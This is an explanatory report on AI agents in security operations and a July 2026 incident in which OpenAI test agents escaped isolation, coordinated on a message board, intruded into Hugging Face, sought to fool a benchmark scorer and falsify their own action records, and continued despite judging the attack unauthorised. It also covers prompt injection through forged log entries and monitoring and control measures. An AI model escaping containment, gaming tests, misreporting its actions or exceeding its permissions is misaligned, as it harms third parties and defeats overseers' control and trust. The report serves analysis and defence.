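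HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody had deployed it, so there were no products to patch. If the weakness had become known after HAWK became a standard, every product that used it would have needed a replacement for it, and attackers could have exploited the products that were slowest to change.

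## Agents in security operations centres

Attackers can use a flaw until every machine is patched, so organisations also need people who notice intrusions as they happen. In a security operations centre, detection software checks logins, network connections and other events against rules and raises an alert when something matches. Analysts then triage the alerts, closing those that look harmless and escalating the rest as possible attacks.

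Most alerts are false alarms. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large company that logged about 415,000 events a day. Simple rules caught 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day.

A single alert can require evidence from several systems. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months in a university's security operations centre, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. When an alert involved a suspicious outside address, analysts checked its reputation, searched the logs for the internal machine that had contacted it, identified the device and looked up its owner. They spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs, and only a small part of the time deciding whether an alert was real.

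### One suspicious login, handled three ways

Imagine that Dana, an accountant, works in Leeds, and that her account logs in from Lisbon at 9:40 on a Tuesday morning.

A fixed rule might raise an alert whenever an account logs in from a country it hasn't used in 90 days. The rule is predictable and takes little compute, but it raises the same alert for an employee on holiday as for an attacker with a stolen password. If the company had the rule lock the account, it would also lock out employees who log in from such a country while travelling.

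A generative model can summarise the alert. It might flag the new location, list possible explanations (travel, a stolen password, or a VPN that makes the connection appear to come from Portugal) and suggest checking Dana's device. This saves some reading, but the model has only the text of the alert, so an analyst still has to do the checks.

An agent can do them itself, and each result affects what it does next:

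1. It lists the same explanations and looks for a record that would help to separate them. It starts with the device, because Dana would normally use the VPN on her work laptop.
2. The login came from an unknown phone. This makes the VPN less likely, but Dana may have bought a phone and gone abroad. The agent checks where her laptop is.
3. The laptop is active on the Leeds office network, and Dana's badge opened the office door at 8:55. If the laptop had been in Lisbon too, the agent might have recommended closing the alert.
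4. The agent checks what the Lisbon session has done, and finds a new rule that forwards Dana's email to an outside address.
5. It looks for evidence against a stolen password, such as a helpdesk ticket that approved the forwarding. It finds none, and confirms that the search works by looking up a ticket it knows exists.
6. It recommends ending the session and resetting the password. If its permissions allow, it ends the session itself and leaves anything more disruptive to an analyst.

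Any of these steps can go wrong. For example, if the agent misread the badge record's time zone, it could place Dana in the office an hour too early.

### Five generations and three prototypes

Vinay (2025), in *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity*, divides such systems into five generations.

| Generation | What it adds | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Single model | Summarises alerts and explains reports | Cannot look anything up |
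| 2. Model with tools | Searches logs and other sources | An early mistake spoils later steps |
| 3. Several agents | Separate agents triage, investigate and check | Agents can get stuck in loops or approve each other's mistakes |
| 4. Standard tool formats | Limits agents to approved, logged tool calls | A correctly formatted query can still be the wrong one |
| 5. Autonomous pipeline | Handles an incident from alert to response | Can disrupt working systems with nobody checking |

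A generation 1 system can summarise Dana's alert, but investigating it requires at least generation 2. The generations describe different properties, so one system can fit several. The university's agent works alone, as in generation 2, and can make only approved calls in a fixed format, as in generation 4.

Lazer and colleagues built three small prototypes on a Mistral model that ran locally. In one, an attacking agent and a defending agent exchanged written plans for two rounds, but nobody measured whether the plans would work.

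Another prototype triaged six invented alerts. Fixed rules caught 75% of the attacks and the agent caught all of them, with no false alarms from either. With only six alerts, 75% must have been three out of four, so the agent caught one more attack than the rules did. The simulated average triage time fell from 7.5 to 6 minutes per alert.

The last prototype looked for unusual network traffic. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for statistical methods. The agent had notes on harmless patterns such as scheduled backups, which probably helped.

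### Tests of investigation

Larger tests give mixed results. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 589 questions about eight simulated attacks on a fictional company. The agents had to search 57 tables of logs and could earn partial credit for finding an intermediate clue. GPT-4o averaged 0.293 out of 1, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606. Newer models would probably do better.

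The *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (2026) tests models on threat hunting, an open-ended search for signs of an attack. No model passed, and the best one met the required standard on only 5 of 13 types of attacker activity.

Some models raise far too many false alarms. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on logs. The models received the logs in separate pieces and could not look anything else up. In one set of tests, every model recognised all five attacks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also flagged 116 of 145 harmless pieces, while GPT-5 flagged 12.

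Amazon Web Services reports good results for its own agent. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested it on 794 cases, and it recognised 97.1% of the attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms. They estimate that experienced analysts recognise 85–90% of attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms, but those estimates come from operational records rather than the same cases. Their results for individual attack types also imply that the agent dismissed only about 69% of false alarms overall, rather than the reported 73.4%.

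### Ten real attacks in 10,000 alerts

About 60% of the cases in Amazon's test were real attacks. Attacks are usually a much smaller share of the alerts in a real centre, so the same false-positive rate would produce many more false alarms for each attack.

Take 10,000 alerts, of which 10 are real. An agent that catches 90% of the real ones escalates 9 of them. If it also wrongly escalates 1% of the other 9,990, that adds about 100 false alarms. Analysts receive about 109 alerts, and only 8% of them are real. In general,

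share of escalated alerts that are real = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

where b is the share of all alerts that are real, d is the share of real ones the agent catches, and f is the share of false alarms it wrongly escalates.

| Real attacks caught | False alarms escalated | Total escalated | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 109 | 8% |
| 100% | 1% | 110 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 19 | 47% |
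| 97.1% | 26.6% | 2,667 | 0.4% |

The agent in the first row is still very useful. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, it cuts the analysts' work from about 1,670 hours to 18. Catching the tenth attack would hardly change the share of escalated alerts that are real, but cutting false escalations by 90% would raise it to almost half.

The last row uses Amazon's overall figures. In the test, about 84% of the alerts the agent escalated were real, but here about 1 in 275 would be. The agent might do better in practice, because many everyday false alarms are repetitive and easy to recognise.

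The attack that the first agent misses is now among 9,891 closed alerts. If analysts rechecked 100 of these at random, they would have about a 1% chance of finding it.

### Attacks closed as false alarms

Canale's simulation suggests that a 90% detection rate may be optimistic for an agent that can close alerts on its own. When language models triaged every alert, they closed about 90% of the false alarms. But they also closed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks that earlier stages had detected, so analysts would never have seen those attacks.

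The experiment also compared Gemini 4 with and without tools. Without tools, and with a single call per alert, it lost 12 of 39 detected attacks. As an agent that could use tools to investigate further, it lost 9, but false alarms rose from 3.3 to 9.3 a day. The difference of three attacks is small, and tools didn't solve the problem of lost attacks.

Limiting which alerts the model could close worked better. In Canale's recommended design, the most serious alerts go straight to analysts, and the model can close others only if it states at least 90% confidence. Over three simulated periods, 102 of 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's output, and Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25. False alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new simulations, however, Gemini 4 lost 4 of 23 attacks.

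A triage agent cannot detect an attack that never raises an alert, and even this design found only about 60% of all attacks. It found 17% of attacks of the types that Canale had held back while tuning it.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports that, in tests on 1,247 alerts, agents often dismissed attacks after their searches returned no records. An empty result can mean that nothing happened or that the agent searched in the wrong place. A system called AIDA, which challenges its own verdict before closing an alert, escalated 23 of the 26 attacks that all five other approaches missed.

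Human analysts also miss attacks. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a centre whose analysts correctly recognise 90% of attacks. In this model, having analysts review every alert instead of about one in eight cut the false-alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7%, but also lowered the detection rate from 97.1% to 88.5%.

### Analysts working with an agent

For the last four months of their fieldwork, Banstola and colleagues let experienced analysts use an agent on real alerts. The agent used a ReAct loop, ran on small open-weight models inside the university, and could read records but not change anything.

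Six analysts used the agent on the 108 alerts in the study. They reused at least part of its draft report in 91% of cases but kept its verdict in only 67%. They often had information that the agent couldn't get from its tools. Of the 40 alerts the agent marked as uncertain, the analysts closed 26 as harmless, including 15 for a type of connection that students commonly set up on their own devices.

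Analysts hardly used the agent until the researchers added screenshots of the original sources to its reports. The screenshots let analysts confirm a finding without repeating the search.

The three heaviest users of the agent saved 30% to 50% of their time, based on their own estimates of how long the work took before. One had a median of 7.6 minutes per alert, compared with an estimated 15 by hand. Another took 20.6 minutes, which was no faster than that analyst's estimate for complex alerts without the agent. Nobody independently checked the verdicts, so the study couldn't measure how many attacks the agent and analysts missed. One analyst found that the agent had invented a suspicious web domain.

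*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports Microsoft's trial of its own phishing agent, in which 167 outside analysts judged emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. By Microsoft's figures, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it. About 83% of the gain came from analysts skipping emails that the agent judged harmless.

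The gain of 6.5 times also depends on the agent making no mistakes, and it made none on the 93 emails in the study. The gain fell to 3.1 times under the assumptions that the agent caught 80% of malicious emails, that 80% of the emails it flagged were malicious, and that malicious emails were more common.

Bono planted wrong verdicts to test how analysts respond to the agent's mistakes. When the agent labelled a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working without the agent. Bono concludes that having people review emails the agent judges harmless has little benefit, and Microsoft's product closes them automatically.

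That conclusion seems too strong. Analysts who saw the wrong verdict still caught 54% of these emails, and they would catch none if the product closed them first. A better check might be to have analysts review some of the emails without seeing the verdict.

### Which steps to leave to an agent

An agent can do more damage by taking a wrong action than by misjudging an alert. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested how four leading models of the time responded to a simulated intrusion, with tools to isolate a machine, block a web domain or reset an account. When the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat, but they also took at least one wrong action in 45% to 82.5% of runs.

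GPT-5.2 acted in every run, typically at about the fourth of 15 steps, and had the highest rate of wrong actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until about the eleventh step and had the lowest rate, but it took no action in 37.5% of runs. The prompt listed all the available responses, which may have made the models more likely to use them.

A simple calculation helps to decide when an agent should act. If p is the probability that the attack is real, L is the loss the action would prevent, and C is the cost of acting on a false alarm, then acting is worthwhile when

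p × L > (1 − p) × C

For a typical escalated alert in the base-rate example, p is about 8%, so L has to be more than 11 times C. Ending Dana's session by mistake would waste a minute of her time, while a thief in her mailbox could redirect a large payment. Shutting down the accounting server might stop the company from paying its staff, so a shutdown needs much stronger evidence. Checks like the ones on Dana's laptop and email can provide that evidence by raising p.

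These costs suggest a different level of freedom for each kind of action:

| Action | Cost if wrong | Sensible arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Search logs, draft a report | Some wasted time | Agent works alone |
| End a session, hold back an email | Minutes for one person | Agent acts and tells an analyst |
| Close an alert | Possibly a missed attack | Agent closes only low-risk alerts, and people recheck some |
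| Lock an account, isolate a laptop | Hours of one person's work | Analyst approves, unless the evidence is strong and delay is dangerous |
| Shut down a server, change a firewall | Many people's work | Analyst approves |

Wrongly closing an alert can be the most damaging mistake in the table, but the risk is easy to underestimate because closing an alert changes nothing on the network.

Vinay recommends read-only access by default and human approval for any change to a system. That is a good starting point, but if the only person who can approve a response is asleep, the approval may come too late to stop an intrusion like the three-hour cloud takeover described earlier.

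### When the evidence is misleading

Agents also have to read text that attackers can write, such as emails, file names and some log entries. *AgentLSD* (2026) warns that forged log entries marking a problem as "resolved" can lead an agent to close a case too early. The effect can last longer if the agent saves the false conclusion in its notes.

In Barnes's tests, obvious instructions planted in the evidence affected the models' actions in at most 7% of runs, while text that fitted the situation affected them in 15% to 25%. Canale likewise found that plausible innocent explanations misled models more often than direct orders did. Such explanations are hard to filter out because real employees write them too.

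*AgentLSD* suggests tracking the source of each piece of evidence and requiring independent confirmation before an agent accepts that a problem is solved, though it didn't test these measures. Sending serious alerts to analysts whatever the model's verdict also helps, because misleading text can't make the model close those alerts if it lacks permission to do so.

In Dana's case, an email from her account saying that she is in Lisbon for a conference would be weak evidence, since whoever logged in could have sent it. The badge record is much better, because a thief who has only her password can't change it.

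## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws when hundreds of them got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI's staff had chosen the test, but no human directed the intrusion, whereas people had picked the targets and approved the riskiest steps in the espionage campaign of 2025. Other AI agents helped Hugging Face work out what the intruders had done.

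The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to exploit a particular vulnerability in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its products. Most of the activity came from a research model OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers can use, played a smaller part.

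### Warnings before the attack

The first signs came during training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on May 12 an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on a shared internal service, asking other agents for it. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately, but others found such notes and started leaving their own. In late May, an internal team saw some of these notes and found that agents had reached the internet without permission.

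In its technical report, OpenAI describes two more chances to catch the problem. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, heavy activity by the agents crashed the shared service. OpenAI blocked the flaws it had found and rebuilt the service, erasing the messages in the process. It resumed testing on July 7. The response leaders still did not know about the message board or how much the agents were communicating.

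By the next day, the agents had a new message board and had reached the internet again by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the software around them. The table shows what followed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 10 | An agent finds Hugging Face login credentials exposed online and shares them with the others |
| July 11–12 | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems and, in under 13 hours, go from one foothold to administrator-level access in several groups of servers |
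| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data |
| July 19 | An alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation of its own agents |
| July 20 | The two companies compare evidence and connect the cases |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
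| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators publish detailed reports |

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection on the day it found it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* makes it sound as if OpenAI had withheld the news, but OpenAI did not know about the connection during the previous nine days. Its failure to notice for that long is almost as worrying as withholding the news would have been.

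In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team received an alert on July 19, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, but it concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI. Those agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters the same day.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the test. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. The agents therefore had far more access than they used, and an attacker who wanted to harm Hugging Face's users could have done much more.

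### What the first accounts got wrong

Early accounts of the attack described one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The figure of 700 comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

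OpenAI first called the main model "pre-release", which suggested a product that was nearly ready. A week later, OpenAI said the model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release and had since deactivated and encrypted.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. In July, both companies had thought that the agents broke in to steal the test's answers. But within hours of meeting on the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They still had to make their results look honest, because they had read that the scorer also checks whether an agent got the flag through the intended vulnerability. Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, apparently to deceive the scorer rather than people.

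OpenAI's technical report still describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions, although its shorter account agrees that most agents already had the right flag. The outside investigators' version is better supported because they read the agents' written reasoning, while Hugging Face could recover only the agents' actions. A log of actions can show that an agent searched a database for a benchmark, but not whether it was looking for answers or for the scorer.

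Agents also noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and probably unauthorised, but continued. This contradicts an early report in Fortune (2026) that the models may not have considered their work cheating.

### How 700 agents worked together

The message board began when one agent asked for help with an impossible task. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and posted over a thousand messages. They soon divided up the work, with some looking for flaws, some for credentials, and some coordinating the others. An agent that called itself PHASEONE (OpenAI redacted the second part of the name) gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Other agents then passed on parts of these assignments.

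The agents planned by splitting a goal into smaller jobs and choosing which agents should do them. They revised the plan constantly as results came in, and no single agent had to hold all of it in its context.

The agents adapted most visibly on July 11. Early that morning, one of them found a way to make Hugging Face's servers release private data. After another agent reproduced and posted the result, hundreds dropped their other projects to target Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it.

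noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions that Hugging Face reconstructed for each day. It rose from 1,135 on July 10 to 7,677 on July 11, or one every 11 seconds. That one day accounts for 44% of the total.

A single agent in a loop changes course in response to its own results. On the message board, one agent's result could change what hundreds of others did next, and messages remained after the agent that wrote them had stopped. The board therefore worked much like Voyager's library of programs. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably would not have.

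Some of these depended on agents giving up their own chances of success. An agent might try an experiment that was likely to ruin its task because the result would be useful to the rest. Other agents recruited volunteers, looking for agents with little of their budget left and pressing them to take part.

Agents also accepted one another's instructions too easily. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems and paused. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Misleading text in the evidence can have a similar effect in a security operations centre, but here the message came from an agent with the same aim and no authority to approve anything.

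OpenAI quotes some agents that called the activity unethical and left, and at least one that acted to stop a transfer of private data. Another agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but raised an ethical concern about doing so, and a different agent rejected the idea. These refusals are encouraging, but they did little to slow the group, because the remaining agents kept what they had already learned.

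The group wasn't very efficient either. Agents duplicated work, ignored requests to pause and blocked one another's access to servers they had broken into. By July 13 they had not found a general way to fool the scorer. Around the start of July 12, a large share of the runs ended at the same time, including those of all the attack's main coordinators. The investigators don't know why. Activity against Hugging Face had already fallen sharply when the company cut off access the next day.

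The new message board also shows the limits of erasing an agent's notes. The old messages disappeared when OpenAI rebuilt its shared service in early July, but deleting files doesn't undo what a model has learned in training. The research model had gone through training while agents were using the first board, and OpenAI later found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had increased sharply during one of the model's training runs. The agents had a replacement board a day after testing resumed, most likely because of a habit learned in training.

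### How Hugging Face detected and reconstructed the attack

Hugging Face had to reconstruct these events as the defender, without knowing that the intrusion was part of a test. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a detection system in which a language model triages security events to separate real signals from everyday noise. The system raised the alarm after connecting several such signals.

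Connecting signals is a good way to identify real attacks when most alerts are false. Suppose one event in 1,000 belongs to an attack, and a warning sign is 20 times as common in attacks as in normal activity. One sign raises the chance of an attack to only about 2%. If the signs are independent, two raise it to 29% and three to 89%. In practice, signs often share a harmless cause, such as a software update that makes many servers behave oddly at once, so a system that simply counts them will overestimate the chance of an attack.

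It isn't clear how quickly Hugging Face acted on the alarm. According to Tom's Hardware, the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put the detection on Saturday, July 11. The company wrote in its own disclosure, published on a Thursday, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Either the alarm came late or the response took two days, and the agents spread widely in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had been a problem.

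The team did better at finding out what had happened. While shutting the attack down, it recovered logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. The first set had more than 17,000 events, which would take a person about 35 eight-hour days to read at one minute each.

Hugging Face had analysis agents work through the full log instead. They did four jobs:

- They put the events in order, to show how the attack had moved through the company's systems.
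- They extracted indicators of compromise.
- They listed the credentials that the intruder had touched, so that the team knew which ones to replace.
- They separated actions that had a real effect from decoys.

Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It published no error rate, and a model that summarises thousands of events can miss some or misread them. But the team also compared the recovered actions with its platform's own log, which is a useful check because that log is separate from the agents' log. The later count, which Schneier quotes, is about 17,600 actions in 6,280 groups. It includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover, so the true number is higher.

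The list of credentials was useful again on July 20, when OpenAI's responders asked Hugging Face about credentials they had found among files that OpenAI's agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and both companies had come across the same outside account, so they were probably investigating the same incident.

Meanwhile, Hugging Face had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, begun to replace other credentials as a precaution and reported the case to law enforcement, all before it knew who the attacker was. Defenders can usually contain an intrusion without knowing who is behind it, but here it would have helped, since OpenAI could have stopped its agents at the source.

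### When hosted models refused to help

The analysis nearly stalled at the start. Hugging Face first sent the logs to leading commercial models hosted online, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The requests had to include the attacker's commands and code, and the filters couldn't tell from the text alone whether the sender was an investigator or an attacker.

The team therefore switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China, and ran it on its own computers (Hugging Face, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, 2026). This also meant that the company did not have to send the logs, which contained working credentials, to anyone else.

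Hugging Face complained in its disclosure that usage policies had blocked its own work while the attacker had ignored them. It guessed that the attacker was using either a hosted model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight model with none. The models in fact belonged to a leading American company that had reduced the safeguards itself for a test. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure.

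The argument for such filters is that a criminal could use the same request to repair or improve an attack, and that attackers would soon claim to be investigating an intrusion if providers trusted everyone who said so. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. Its experience is better evidence against filters that judge only the text of a request than against safety measures in general. A provider can allow more once it has checked who a customer is, though the check is of little use if it begins during an attack. OpenAI soon added Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders.

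Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need one. This is sensible for a company that already has the hardware and expertise to run models. A school or small hospital probably has neither, and would need a security firm or a provider willing to verify it in advance.

The refusals also complicate the debate over open-weight models, because the lack of outside control that makes these models easier to misuse also let a defender keep working. The incident shows that defenders can benefit from open-weight models, but one case can't show whether that benefit outweighs the added risk of misuse.

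### Breaking in for a test score

The test was meant to measure what OpenAI's models could do, so a high score obtained by cheating was of no use to the company. Such cheating is called reward hacking, which means that a system earns a reward without doing what the people who set the reward wanted. A well-known older example is an OpenAI experiment in which an agent in a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the race.

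An impossible task makes the problem worse. Suppose a success earns 1 point, while an honest failure and an admission of defeat both earn 0. Even a trick with a 1% chance of working then has a higher expected score, 0.01, than either honest option. Exams that give no credit for "I don't know" reward guessing in the same way.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks before the incident, and some of these may have no solution. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one the models had solved before. Agents that were allowed to reason more were also more likely to join the board, so the persistence that normally helps agents finish long tasks made this failure worse.

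Training had probably strengthened the habit. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and received a high reward. Checking only the final result can't distinguish a copy from legitimate work, so the training reinforced the cheating. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

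The attack did not improve the score, because OpenAI was using its own version of the scorer, which did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents spent days trying to defeat such a check, but they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

This makes the agents look more like a group pursuing a narrow aim, without regard for anyone outside it, than one with large ambitions of its own. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That seems right, but the agents still took over the company's servers. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, compared them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage so they can replace it.

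The software around the model also affected how often it attacked. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and harness of a finished product. This result is good news for ordinary users, though the experiments were preliminary. It is less reassuring for a test with tens of thousands of agents, because even if only seven had attacked instead of 700, they could still have shared a working method with the other agents on the board.

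### How much was ordinary bad security?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company at first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Some security specialists think the first interpretation was more accurate. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the intrusion a major failure of operational security "rather than an AI capability result". He points out that every agent could reach a shared service that was connected to the internet, so their test environments were not really separate. Engineers who build isolated environments, such as those in web browsers, have long assumed that something will eventually get out, so they add further barriers and monitoring.

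OpenAI's own account supports much of this. Many agents used the same login for the shared service. OpenAI had software that reads models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. Staff saw warning signs in May, June and July but let the work continue or resume. Hugging Face had weaknesses too, and some of its users had left working credentials where anyone could find them.

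But Horatau's conclusion goes too far. The agents found several previously unknown flaws in the software of two organisations and combined them into a working attack within days, which is evidence about their capability as well as about security. Bad isolation explains how the agents could get out, but not why they tried, or why hundreds of them joined an attack that they described in their own reasoning as out of bounds.

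Cotra takes nearly the opposite view in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). She calls it a "losing battle" to rely only on securing test environments, because agents with the same motives will be much better at finding holes in six months. That is a good reason to work on the motives too, but even a barrier that delays agents for only a few hours helps a lot if someone is watching and can stop the run.

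### What OpenAI changed

In response, OpenAI now runs untrusted code from models in more strongly isolated virtual machines, with separate controls on their network access. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

OpenAI has extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Severe alerts now go to staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, since the company improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, and an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour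 will be harder to recognise.

This kind of monitoring would have worked well here because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Written reasoning is often incomplete, though, so monitoring can't always depend on it.

The 30-minute rule may matter more than the monitors. In June, OpenAI staff traced an alert to the right test, but the test went on. Runs used to continue unless someone decided to stop them, whereas the new rule requires a pause unless someone can show that nothing is wrong. False alarms will now interrupt research, and too many of them may lead staff to dismiss alerts quickly.

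OpenAI is also changing its training to reward models that correctly report a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely. In the example above, if stopping earned 0.2 points instead of nothing, a trick with a 1% chance of success would no longer be worth trying. But a model with a 10% chance of solving a hard task honestly would then also score better by giving up. The grader therefore has to distinguish impossible tasks from difficult ones, and nobody knows exactly which of the 198 unsolved tasks are impossible. Other new training teaches models to distrust instructions from agents without the authority to give them, and to stay within their original permissions on long tasks.

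### The limits of the outside investigation

Much of what is known about the agents' motives depends on an investigation by three people who spent six days at OpenAI. They agreed on seven questions with the company and focused mostly on July 7–13. The agreement excluded the earlier message boards from training, the later break-in at OpenAI itself, how the behaviour had arisen, and whether the company's remedies were adequate. The investigators had no access to the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

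The roughly 1,300 transcripts were also far too long for the investigators to read, at about the length of 10,000 novels in total, according to Semafor. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse them, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". Cotra told Axios that the team did not believe the model had deceived them but could not confirm this. Hugging Face had unknowingly avoided this problem when it switched to a model from another developer.

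Critics objected that three people and a week of activity were far too little for an incident of this size, and that a company shouldn't control the scope and editing of an investigation into itself. The investigators took no payment, but they acknowledged that they had considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions. In its favour, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice when they found gaps in the data and gave them the agents' unedited reasoning, which companies rarely share.

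These limits affect some findings more than others. The message count comes from a direct copy of the message board, so it is unlikely to be far off. The investigators measured the July 11 move to Hugging Face by having a model sort a reconstructed set of messages by topic, so those figures could be imprecise. Counts that depend on a model's reading of the transcripts, such as how many agents had a particular motive, are also uncertain. The report can't be used to estimate how likely a similar incident is, because that depends on the training and the earlier warnings, which were outside its scope.

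OpenAI's own report also has gaps. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that it omits the instructions the agents received. In July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

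Schneier asked why the United States wasn't prosecuting OpenAI under its main law against computer intrusion. He compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment that also escaped and spread to other people's computers. The worm's author was convicted, but courts found that he had meant to gain access to those computers. Intent would be harder to show at OpenAI, where someone would need to have meant for its agents to enter Hugging Face, although staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission weeks earlier.

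## The attacks of autumn 2026 and who gains from agents

The Hugging Face intrusion was unusual because no human attacker directed it. In the attacks that multiplied in autumn 2026, people still chose the victims, and agents then did much of the work. These attacks are the first large-scale evidence on whether agents help attackers or defenders more.

### A rise that began in September

On September 22, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at a record pace, but nobody had yet observed a matching rise in attacks. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in attacks since September.

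The agency published this finding on November 24 in a post titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the exploited weaknesses were new. The NCSC found that agents work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly, learn from failures at once and cost little to run. Attackers combined free attack software with cheap open-weight models, or with hosted models reached through illegal resellers. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that private security companies were also seeing a rise.

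Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven a day in the spring. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but the count covers all unauthorised access, and a single intrusion at a shared supplier can lead many customers to file reports. *CyberStrikeAI 44 AI Agents Target Japanese Organizations* (Jungco, 2026) describes one campaign that clearly used agents.

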